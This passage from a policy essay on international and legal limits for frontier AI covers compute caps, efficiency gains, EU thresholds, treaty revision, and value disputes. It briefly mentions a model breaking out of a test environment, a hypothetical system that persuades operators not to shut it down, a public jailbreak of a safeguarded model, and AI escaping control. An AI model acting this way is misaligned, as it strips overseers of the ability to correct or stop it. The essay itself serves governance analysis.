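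Regulators can count post-training as training, but they would need a separate rule for the compute used to run a finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes methods that improve a model's abilities at this stage. Reasoning models, for example, do better when they run longer on a question. A cap on training would not prevent this. Barnett thinks inspectors might still notice if dangerous results took a lot of compute, because only large, monitored data centers could supply it. But a model that needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful, so a rule about use would have to cover far more machines.

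A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability for 3 percent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would not count the teacher's compute, since the same outputs can help train many models and an auditor may not be able to tell where they came from. The AI Act's introductory text, by contrast, lists generating such data among the activities that count. Under a global cap, companies could keep using today's largest models as teachers. That would help many developers catch up to the frontier at the time the cap began, though distillation alone wouldn't take them past it.

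Combined models create another gap. If a company joined ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one system, Erben and colleagues would count the system's training compute as 10²⁵ FLOP, not the combined 10²⁶. They found no evidence that companies combine models to hide compute, but concede that some could.

### How fast a cap loses its force

By the estimate given earlier, better training methods would weaken MIRI's cap threefold each year. If efficiency instead grows g-fold a year, then after t years a cap of C allows what would take

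C × gᵗ

today. A cap that starts below some existing run of size R therefore allows a model of that run's level after

t = log(R/C) / log(g) years

Take a cap 100 times below a given run.

| Yearly gain in efficiency, g | Years until the cap allows that run's level | What the cap allows after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | 4 times as much |
| 3 | 4.2 | 9 times as much |
| 10 | 2 | 100 times as much |
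| 50 | 1.2 | 2,500 times as much |

A threefold gain is at the low end of recent estimates. Epoch AI published a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate. These figures describe training and don't measure the falling price of using a model.

The range is so wide because companies rarely publish how much compute they use. Researchers often pick a level of ability, find the first model that reached it, and see how much less compute later models needed. With few models to compare, one unusual pair can distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be more than 200 million times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and got estimates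 from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but warned that the method was unreliable.

A cap on training compute might itself slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the biggest improvements of the past decade helped large training runs much more than small ones. They cut the compute needed by a factor of several thousand at the largest scales, but perhaps by a factor of only 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is less than the gain from better hardware. If so, part of the measured progress came from companies training ever larger models, which a cap would stop. In an extreme case modeled in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), abilities stop rising once compute stops growing.

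Drafters shouldn't rely on that. The experiments behind the finding used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. If AI systems take over more of the research, g could even rise. A treaty agency could measure g directly by training a model at the cap every year and testing what it could do.

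### Lowering the number

To hold ability constant, a regulator would have to divide the cap by g every year. At a tenfold yearly gain, MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² within two years. But 16 H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, can perform that many operations in about a week. Two years into the treaty, someone with an unregistered cluster could train in about a week a model that would have required an illegal run when the treaty began.

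The agency could then register progressively smaller clusters. Barnett expects limits on compute to become unworkable eventually if efficiency keeps improving, for example once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would therefore need some restriction on research, which inspectors could check partly by interviewing researchers. Those interviews would be much less useful if AI systems were doing the research.

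Legislators could write the law so that the cap fell tenfold every year without a new decision. That would avoid delay but would lock in a guess about how fast efficiency would grow. If efficiency grew threefold a year, then after two years developers could do only about a tenth of what the cap first allowed. If it grew fiftyfold a year, they could do 25 times as much as the drafters intended.

Some of the loss would come before a treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their cap to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time the cap applies.

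### Limiting the ability itself

A law banning systems that can copy themselves to other computers without help would not need updating every time training became cheaper. But it would have to rely on tests, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would have a strong incentive to build a model that narrowly passes them.

Researchers have tried to make the measurement less arbitrary by combining results from varied tests into a single score of general ability, a method included in the European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. This makes it harder to succeed by preparing for one test, but the tests become less informative as models approach full marks, so officials would have to keep replacing them.

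The AI Act uses both capability and compute. A model meets the legal test if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A model that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to meet this test, but the company can contest that with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

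A definition that covers whatever systems are most advanced at the time keeps up with the technology automatically. It suits a rule about which companies should do extra testing, but it would be close to useless as a cap. A system that was dangerous when it led the field would fall outside the definition once better ones appeared, even though it was no safer.

### Letting a regulator move the line

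EU legislators expected the 10²⁵ threshold to become outdated. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to change it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance when algorithms improve. A delegated act is a rule the Commission makes under powers the legislature has given it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission consults experts from the member states before adopting a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, and either can at any time revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

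The EU could therefore move its threshold within about six months of deciding to, without reopening the Act, but it has not made that decision. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments that September on plans for an update. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that the Commission had still not committed to one. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give makers of high-risk systems more time, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, but it left the threshold at 10²⁵.

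People who agree that the threshold is outdated can disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but France and Germany pushed to raise it to spare their companies. Erben and colleagues also recommended raising it, to 10²⁶, and reviewing it twice a year. They wanted the EU's small staff to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they noted that society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous.

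Even a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP might not keep the list of covered models that short. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of April 2025. Its middle forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. It has to rise if it is meant to pick out the leading models, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. A threshold meant to hold back a fixed level of ability has to fall. If legislators ask a regulator to keep the threshold up to date without choosing between these aims, they leave the most important decision in the law to the regulator.

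Erben and colleagues also considered an automatic rule that would keep the threshold at, say, a tenth of the largest known training run. This could work for the EU's purpose, though companies might time their announcements to influence it. But a cap set that way would never rise, because it would stop anyone from setting a new record.

### Adjusting a treaty without ratifying it again

Governments faced a similar problem with the ozone layer. In the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, they mostly promised to do research and left specific cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals for later. The Montreal Protocol set the first cuts in 1987, and its drafters expected the science to change.

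The Montreal Protocol separates two kinds of revision. To tighten the schedule for a chemical already on its lists, the parties adopt an adjustment. They must first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, as long as these include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The adjustment binds every party, even one that voted against it, six months after the official notice. To control a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

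The original Protocol would have halved developed countries' consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed that to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. They made both changes through adjustments, which countries did not have to ratify.

At a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, the difference between the two procedures would matter a great deal for AI.

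| Procedure | Delay after the decision | Growth in what an unchanged cap allows meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | 3 to 6 months | 1.8 to 3.2 times |
| Montreal adjustment | About 6 months | About 3.2 times |
| Montreal amendment of 2016, on refrigerants | Just over 2 years | More than 100 times |

An AI treaty with a Montreal-style procedure could quickly lower a compute cap. But if developers shifted their effort from training models to running finished ones, the parties would have to add a new subject to the treaty, which would probably take an amendment.

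The United States and China are also unlikely to let other countries outvote them on a matter they consider vital to their security. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by giving both countries a veto, but either could then block a cut needed to keep the cap effective.

An adjustment might not bind companies either. In 2006 a US appeals court held that a later decision by the Montreal parties, about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, was not law that American courts could enforce. The parties' decision was not a formal adjustment, but the case shows why Congress would need to write into its own statute that the American cap follows the treaty's.

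### Deciding when to relax a limit

A cap that governments can tighten quickly still needs an end, unless they mean it to be permanent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined nine arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none lists conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover a country that wants to leave before then.

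The study imagines a cap on training compute signed by China and the members of NATO. Some weaker countries stay outside, and no member can switch off another's chips. The members raise the cap in steps, each time they meet a relaxation condition. Finke judges the possible conditions by four criteria, here in order of importance:

1. **Accuracy.** The members can meet the condition only if the risk has really fallen, even when companies try hard to satisfy it on paper.
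2. **Preservation of sovereignty.** A government can still change course if its view of AI changes.
3. **Verifiability.** Everyone can tell whether the members have met the condition.
4. **Precedent.** Governments have used something similar successfully before.

The study scores seven types of condition. The order reflects an assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

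| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
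| Members specify the condition later | Not scored | High | Not scored | Medium |

Some of these scores are debatable. The precedent for having no condition is scored as medium, but Finke's own discussion rates it as low. The high verifiability score for an incident-free period also seems too generous, since it can be unclear, according to the study, whether an AI system, its user or its maker caused the harm. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025, so drafters would have to specify how serious an incident must be to count. Somebody who wanted to keep the limit could cause one deliberately. Even a few years without incidents under capped models would be weak evidence about the safety of more powerful ones.

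A fixed end date for the cap is easy to check, but companies that expected the cap to lapse could spend its final year preparing to train the day after. The cap could instead end when a global AI project begins, which would let members replace their race with joint work at a pace they chose together. But if the treaty required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep the cap in force by staying out.

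Preparedness means progress in AI safety research and in society's ability to withstand harm. It scores highest on the most important criterion, but it has no agreed test. A council of experts could estimate the remaining risk, though governments might weigh mass unemployment against human extinction differently from the council. A narrower test can mislead. In one case from the study, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get a protected AI system to answer ten harmful requests, and none got answers to all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If governments had relied on the first result, they would have relaxed the limit because of a safeguard that didn't hold.

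### Five years, then perhaps two more

Finke therefore recommends writing the conditions later. The cap would apply from the start and last five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. Any member could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

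The ozone convention is the model for agreeing on the goal first and the details later, but it imposed no binding cuts while members negotiated those details. AI moves too fast to go without limits for that long, so under this plan the restrictions come first, and members work out how to relax them while they are in force.

The five-year term is a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a set date unless it is renewed. Such clauses favor those who want the law to end. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 after ten years because Congress did not renew it, although the debate over guns was unsettled. Under this plan, a government eager to resume training could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the term to run out. One variation in the study would let a chosen group of members approve the next phase, which would make blocking harder.

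The EU uses the opposite default. The Commission's power over the EU threshold also runs for five years, but it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it. An AI treaty could likewise keep its cap by default until members agreed on conditions for raising it, but governments that doubted the danger would then be less willing to join.

Five years is also a long time to leave the cap unchanged. If efficiency improved threefold each year, developers could by then do within the cap what would take 243 times the cap's compute today. With a tenfold yearly gain, the multiple would be 100,000. The members could end up negotiating over when to relax a cap that no longer constrained anyone.

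Lowering the number would not remove every pressure. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, during which chips pile up while nobody uses them to train better models. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after five years each country would have about 1,000 times as much as at the start. A country that secretly resumed training could then advance much faster than before the pause.

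In the main example, one country starts six months ahead. When the pause begins, its rival would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years later, it would need less than six months. The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond as the pause goes on, so it needs more monitoring. After 18.9 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement was worth. Verified safety research by both sides extends that period to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

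All of these are shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to stop frontier development from 2035 to 2040. The exact months deserve little weight, because Gan chose the inputs for illustration, and doubling the cost of monitoring makes cooperation impossible from the first day. The mechanism is more persuasive. A treaty that stops training but lets chips accumulate becomes easier to break every month, which is a reason to limit the growth of chip stocks too, or to hold the first review well before the fifth year.

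### When a treaty says nothing about leaving

Finke bases the four months' notice for withdrawal on construction times. If a country outside the treaty began building a data center large enough to match the members, Finke wants the members to be free to respond before it opens, and the fastest such project so far took about four months. That is short for a treaty, since roughly seven in ten of a sample of 86 agreements required longer notice, and MIRI's draft requires a year. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

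People who think nobody should ever build superintelligence might leave out terms for ending or leaving the treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would then supply the rules. Article 54 lets the parties end any treaty if they all consent. Under Article 56, a single state may withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and the state must give at least 12 months' notice. A ban meant to be permanent would be unlikely to imply that right.

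Article 62 lets a party leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke suggests that this might apply if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That seems doubtful, because negotiators would discuss such countries and could hardly claim later that they had not foreseen them. A state would have a better case under Article 60, which lets parties suspend or end a treaty after another party's serious breach, such as running a secret data center.

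The United States is not a party, but its government accepts many of these rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. For a powerful country, a legal duty to stay in a treaty may matter less than its judgment of the danger. Finke warns that governments become more likely to cheat if they have too little freedom to leave. An open withdrawal with four months' notice gives the other parties time to react, unlike a secret training run.

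### Whether this is still one fixed limit

A limit written as a fixed number loosens every year, so somebody has to keep changing the number to keep the limit equally strict. Drafters therefore have to choose whether to hold the number or the strictness constant.

A single treaty or statute can still keep up if it includes a power to revise its own limits. The Commission can move the AI Act's threshold without a new law, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol brought its phase-out forward without a new treaty. The protocol's drafters fixed the aim and the procedure but left the schedule open to change. An AI agreement or law would need an aim definite enough to show when a regulator had set the threshold wrongly. "No model more capable than the best one of December 2026" would be definite enough if someone could measure capability, whereas "Reflect the state of the art" could justify moving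 the threshold in either direction.

A treaty or statute has a weaker claim to be a single limit once the number it sets is no longer the right thing to control. Regulating research or how people use finished models would require a treaty amendment or a new statute. If only some countries ratified the amendment, members of the same treaty would be under different limits. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right and a cap doesn't slow the gains, the number in MIRI's treaty would stop being the right thing to control in about two years, when a week on 16 unregistered chips could achieve what the cap was meant to prevent.

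## Whether one ruling can settle a dispute about values

Even if regulators could measure exactly what every new model can do and keep a cap equally strict from year to year, someone would still have to decide how strict it should be. That decision depends partly on values, which people can keep disputing after they agree on the facts.

### What the facts leave open

Suppose two officials accept the earlier figure of a million lives lost to a one-year delay, and agree that the delay would lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. One official counts only the eight billion people alive today, so the delay saves 800,000 lives on average, which is too few to justify losing a million. The other also counts people who would otherwise be born in later centuries. If there would be 100 billion of them, the delay saves another ten million lives on average, which easily justifies it. Because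 the officials already accept the same forecasts, better forecasts won't resolve their disagreement.

| Question | What evidence could show | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable? | The chance of a catastrophe and the likely benefits | Whether any benefit justifies a 1 percent chance of extinction |
| Who may impose it on whom? | Who would be harmed if a system escaped control | Whether a company may endanger people who never agreed to it |
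| Should some systems never exist? | Whether anyone could control a superintelligence | Whether people should build one even if they could |
| Who decides? | Whose forecasts have been accurate | Whether voters, experts, judges or companies should have the last word |

Consent is a problem for both sides. A patient may accept a one in four chance of dying in surgery, but a surgeon can't accept it on the patient's behalf, and most people exposed to AI risk have never agreed to bear that risk. A ban also affects people without their consent, since it could deny a treatment to a dying patient who would gladly have taken the risk.

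People who agree that power over AI shouldn't be concentrated draw opposite conclusions. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objects to the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power" and wants individuals to direct AI toward their own goals. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that Phil Aroneanu, who runs the campaign group Irreplaceable, wants a freeze because a few billionaire executives are making the decisions now. Amodei says AI should be governed through a legitimate democratic process, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, but that doesn't settle which process to use or which country's voters should decide.

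### The argument against a final ruling

A court, legislature or treaty conference could answer these questions with a single decision. The argument that this wouldn't settle them has five steps:

1. Informed people disagree about the values behind a limit and will go on disagreeing.
2. A ruling changes what the law requires of them, but not what they believe.
3. The losers can return through elections, appointments, amendment and repeal.
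4. A ruling that uses words such as "safe" or "control" lets people restart the dispute as an argument about what those words mean.
5. So no ruling ends the dispute, however final its authors meant it to be.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls explained why people who reason honestly from the same evidence can reach different conclusions. He called the causes of this disagreement the burdens of judgment. Evidence can be complex and conflicting, people give the same considerations different weights, and their experiences shape those weights. The parent of a child with an incurable disease and an engineer who has watched a model break out of a test environment might read the same report on AI risk and want different laws, without either being ignorant or selfish.

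But the burdens of judgment don't prove that a disagreement will last forever. Americans once disagreed about whether slavery was wrong, and almost nobody defends it now. The first step describes what usually happens over years or decades, and a limit on AI would have to last that long.

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people will always dispute the meaning of terms such as "democracy" and "art". To call a country democratic is partly to praise it, and democracy has several elements that people can rank differently. "Human control" has the same features. It could mean a billion people each directing their own AI, as Zuckerberg wants, or a government agency able to switch off any system. A law requiring human control would leave a judge to choose between these meanings.

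Even a less loaded word can be unclear in some cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. It plainly covers a car, but it's less clear whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car. Hart called this uncertainty open texture. Suppose a law bans AI that people can't control, and a company builds a system that always obeys a shutdown command but is very good at persuading its operators not to give one. A judge couldn't tell from a dictionary whether the company broke the law. The judge would have to ask what danger the law was meant to prevent and how much of it to tolerate, so the parties would be arguing about values again.

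A compute threshold leaves less room for disputes about values, because an auditor can check whether a training run used more than 10²⁵ FLOP without deciding how much risk is tolerable. But choosing that number required a value judgment, which opponents can still challenge.

### Two rulings meant to be final

In his inaugural address on 4 March 1857, President James Buchanan said the Supreme Court would settle the question of slavery in the western territories "speedily and finally". Two days later the court decided *Dred Scott v. Sandford*. It held that Black Americans descended from enslaved people could not be US citizens, and that Congress had no power to ban slavery in the territories.

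Abraham Lincoln, then a lawyer in Illinois, answered in June that opponents would not resist the ruling but would try to get the court to overrule it. As president in 1861, Lincoln accepted that a decision binds the parties to the case. But he said that if one lawsuit could irrevocably fix policy on questions that affected everyone, the people would have "ceased to be their own rulers". In 1862 Congress banned slavery in the territories despite the ruling. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, and the Fourteenth reversed the ruling on citizenship in 1868.

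The amendments came only after a civil war, which had deeper causes than one judgment. The example doesn't show that law never settles anything, since the amendments have lasted. Unlike the ruling, they had the support of a victorious army and, later, of a public that had come to agree with them.

Abortion is a closer test, because the court openly asked both sides to stop fighting over it. The court recognized a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973). In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), three justices in the majority called on the two sides to "end their national division by accepting a common mandate rooted in the Constitution". They kept the core of the right but let states regulate abortion early in pregnancy, as long as the rules didn't place an "undue burden" on that right. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, compared the decision to *Dred Scott* and argued that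 taking the question away from voters made the conflict worse.

Lawyers spent the next three decades arguing over what an undue burden was. In 2016 the Supreme Court struck down a Texas law requiring doctors who performed abortions to have admitting privileges at a nearby hospital. Four years later it had to rule on a nearly identical law in Louisiana. It struck that down too, but the five justices in the majority disagreed about how the undue burden test worked.

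Opponents also worked to change the court. Donald Trump promised in 2016 to appoint justices who would overturn *Roe*, and appointed three. All of them joined the five-justice majority that overruled *Roe* and *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. *Dobbs* didn't end the dispute either. Less than six weeks later, Kansas voted about 59 to 41 percent against an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state's constitution.

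The losers in *Casey* did everything the argument predicts, but the right that the ruling protected lasted another 30 years. Supporters of MIRI's treaty would be very pleased with a 30-year halt, even if people argued about it the whole time.

### Settlements that lasted

*Dred Scott* and *Casey* are famous partly because they failed. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down state bans on interracial marriage. A year later, Gallup found that only 20 percent of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people. By 2021, 94 percent did. Opinion changed slowly, and when Alabama removed the unenforceable ban from its constitution in 2000, about 40 percent of voters wanted to keep it. But nobody organized a serious campaign to reverse the ruling, which mattered a great deal to the couples it protected and affected its opponents very little.

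Britain ended hanging for murder without waiting for the public to agree. Parliament suspended the death penalty for five years in 1965 and made the change permanent in December 1969. MPs were still rejecting attempts to bring it back in 1994. According to the British Social Attitudes survey, support for the death penalty did not fall below half until 2014. The trial period gave both sides evidence before the permanent decision, and many people who disliked the law lived with it afterwards.

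Limits on embryo research may be the best comparison with limits on AI, because both restrict what scientists may do. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Its members disagreed about the moral status of an embryo, and three of the 16 opposed all research on them. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it.

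However, the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers for decades, because they could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 two teams kept them alive for 12 or 13 days, and by 2024 Britain's fertility regulator favored extending the limit to 28 days. The agreement came under pressure once it began to stop work that scientists could do.

An AI cap would face that pressure from the start. It would stop companies that have invested billions of dollars from doing work they already know how to do, and the benefits they gave up might grow each year. The histories of *Loving* and the 14-day limit suggest that a settlement is more likely to last when the losers have little reason to keep fighting. A narrow ban on superintelligence would leave companies free to sell other AI products, so it is more likely to meet that condition than a low compute cap.

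### Deciding what to do while people disagree

Many legal philosophers would say that people who argue against final rulings expect too much of the law. In *On Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation* (1997), Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer argued that one of law's main tasks is to settle what people must do, so that they don't have to reargue every question. In their view, law can do this without persuading anyone. Google and Anthropic could disagree about the risk of extinction and still obey the same cap, just as drivers who disagree about how fast is safe can obey the same speed limit.

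Alexander and Schauer concluded that officials should follow the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution even when they think it is wrong, and they rejected Lincoln's refusal to treat *Dred Scott* as national policy. Following the Court gives people stability, but it also makes mistaken rulings last longer, and in the case of *Dred Scott* Lincoln's refusal seems justified.

Jeremy Waldron agrees that people who disagree still need a common course of action, but he prefers that elected legislatures choose it rather than courts. *Law and Disagreement* (1999) argues that voting respects people who disagree because it counts each view equally. The Supreme Court also settles its disagreements by voting, but only its nine justices can vote. Under a statute, the losers know that someone heard them and that they can try again. Waldron therefore sees the third step of the argument, that losers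 can come back and repeal a law, as part of what makes the law fair to them rather than as a defect.

This is a good reason to prefer a statute to a court order, but it is weaker when the risk is global. Congress represents American voters. If a model trained in Texas could kill people in Kenya, Kenyans would have no vote on the law that allowed it. A treaty would give their government a say, although under MIRI's draft it would have much less say than the United States or China.

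Joseph Raz explained how a decision can bind people who think it is wrong. If two people take a dispute to an arbitrator but each weighs the arguments again before deciding whether to obey, the arbitration is pointless. The arbitrator's decision has to replace the reasons they were arguing about. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz held that an authority is normally justified when people act better on the reasons that apply to them by following it than by relying on their own judgment.

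Anthropic's engineers probably know more about their models than a government agency would, so the agency might fail that test on technical questions. It does better on coordination, because it can require both Anthropic and a rival company to slow down, which an engineer who thinks everyone should slow down can't do.

Raz also thought that people must be able to tell what an authority requires without reopening the argument it was meant to settle. A 60-day wait passes that test easily, but a law against "unacceptable risk" mostly doesn't, because a company has to decide what is acceptable before it knows whether it has complied. Drafters can therefore either settle the value question themselves and specify a number, or use a vague word and leave the question to a regulator or a judge.

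### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on why

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another way to live with disagreement. People often accept the same rule for different reasons. One person might want to protect an endangered frog because of its value to medicine, and another because God made it. Both can vote for the same law without discussing their reasons.

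Steve Bannon and Susan Rice can both support a ban on superintelligence even if their reasons differ. One supporter may fear extinction, another mass unemployment, and a third may think people have no business building something more intelligent than themselves, but the ban gives each of them what they want for now.

People who support the ban for different reasons may disagree once it needs changing. If researchers proved that they could control a superintelligence, those who feared extinction might be ready to lift the ban, while those who feared for their jobs would have a new reason to keep it. Finke similarly argues that governments would have to agree on why they are limiting AI, as well as on the limit itself, before they could judge whether it was time to relax it. Handing that judgment to an expert council would not remove the disagreement.

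Pope Leo XIV is more optimistic about how much agreement exists. On 30 October 2026 he told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known and that institutions, especially international ones, are needed to put them into practice, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. One such principle is that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

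Few governments would openly reject that principle, and plenty of international law began with principles just as broad. But two officials who accept it could still disagree about whether to allow a training run with a 1 percent chance of disaster. The pope may well be right that new institutions are what's missing, but they would still have to settle much of this dispute.

### What can be undone

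Congress can repeal a ban on superintelligence, but it may not be able to do anything if a company builds a superintelligent system that escapes control. Supporters of a limit think this difference should decide policy while people disagree.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied choices of this kind in 1974, using the example of developing a wild area that nobody could later restore. Their reasoning can be applied to AI with a simple model. Suppose that superintelligence, if it is safe, would bring a benefit of B in each of the next two decades. The chance that it is unsafe is p, and an unsafe one would cause a loss of L. On average, building it now is worth

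(1 − p) × 2B − p × L

If researchers would find out during the first decade whether it is safe, people could wait and build it only if it was. They would lose the first decade's benefit but avoid the loss, so waiting is worth

(1 − p) × B

At a 10 percent chance that it is unsafe, waiting is better than building now if the loss is more than nine times B, while a permanent ban is better than building now only if the loss is more than 18 times B. Someone who puts the loss at 12 times B would therefore prefer waiting to building now, and building now to a permanent ban.

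A ten-year pause for research gives people who disagree about values some common ground, since a person can support it without opposing superintelligence. But if the research taught nobody anything, the only effect of waiting would be to lose ten years of benefits.

Limits can do permanent harm too. If a ban delays a cure, lifting it later won't help the people who died waiting. A country that falls behind a hostile rival may never catch up, and an agency with the power to monitor every data center might be able to resist being abolished. Only the last of these harms could make a limit hard to reverse, and none is as complete as extinction.

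The difference between a limit and a catastrophe also creates a problem for the people who rely on it. To prevent something irreversible, they have to win every vote for as long as the danger lasts, while their opponents need to win only once. If the chance of repeal is r each year, a limit survives n years with probability

(1 − r)ⁿ

A law with a 5 percent yearly chance of repeal has about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and about a 21 percent chance of lasting 30. In Waldron's view, a law is fair because the losing side can come back and try to change it. That opportunity is a serious weakness in a ban that must never lapse, but it matters less if the limit only has to last until researchers solve the safety problem.

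### Public buy-in and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which Bannon, Rice and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio all signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep control of the result, and the public gives its "strong" buy-in.

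The two conditions reflect a dispute about values as well as facts. Scientists might show that a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping control, but their training doesn't entitle them to accept that chance for everybody else, so the statement gives the public a separate veto. The two judgments overlap somewhat, because scientists who call a system safe have already decided how much risk is acceptable.

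The statement doesn't define buy-in. It could mean 51 percent of Americans in a poll, two-thirds of voters in a referendum, or a majority in every country. If buy-in required a majority in every country, one reluctant country could keep the ban in force for all the others. If the world's population counted as one public, a large majority in Asia could accept the risk for Europeans who had rejected it.

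In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute released with the statement, 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Both groups oppose developing it now, but only the first could support lifting the ban once scientists had that proof. A poll meant to measure buy-in would have to count them separately.

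Lifting the ban might also be irreversible. If the public changed its mind a year after a superintelligence started running, a second vote might achieve nothing. A brief swing in public opinion shouldn't be enough to lift the ban, and some countries already protect their constitutions from such swings. Sweden's parliament must approve a constitutional change twice, with a general election in between. A superintelligence law could set the same requirement for lifting the ban. This still wouldn't produce agreement, but it would give opponents a full election campaign to make their case.

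The statement is not legally binding, because its signers acted as individuals and no legislature has adopted its text. A year later, some American campaigners went to court instead.

### The lawsuit to freeze five companies

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want the judge to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

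No court had ruled on the complaint by 13 November, and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop business practices that break other laws. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
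- trying to build superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence, which is AI broadly as smart as people
- deploying AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its own developers could lose control of

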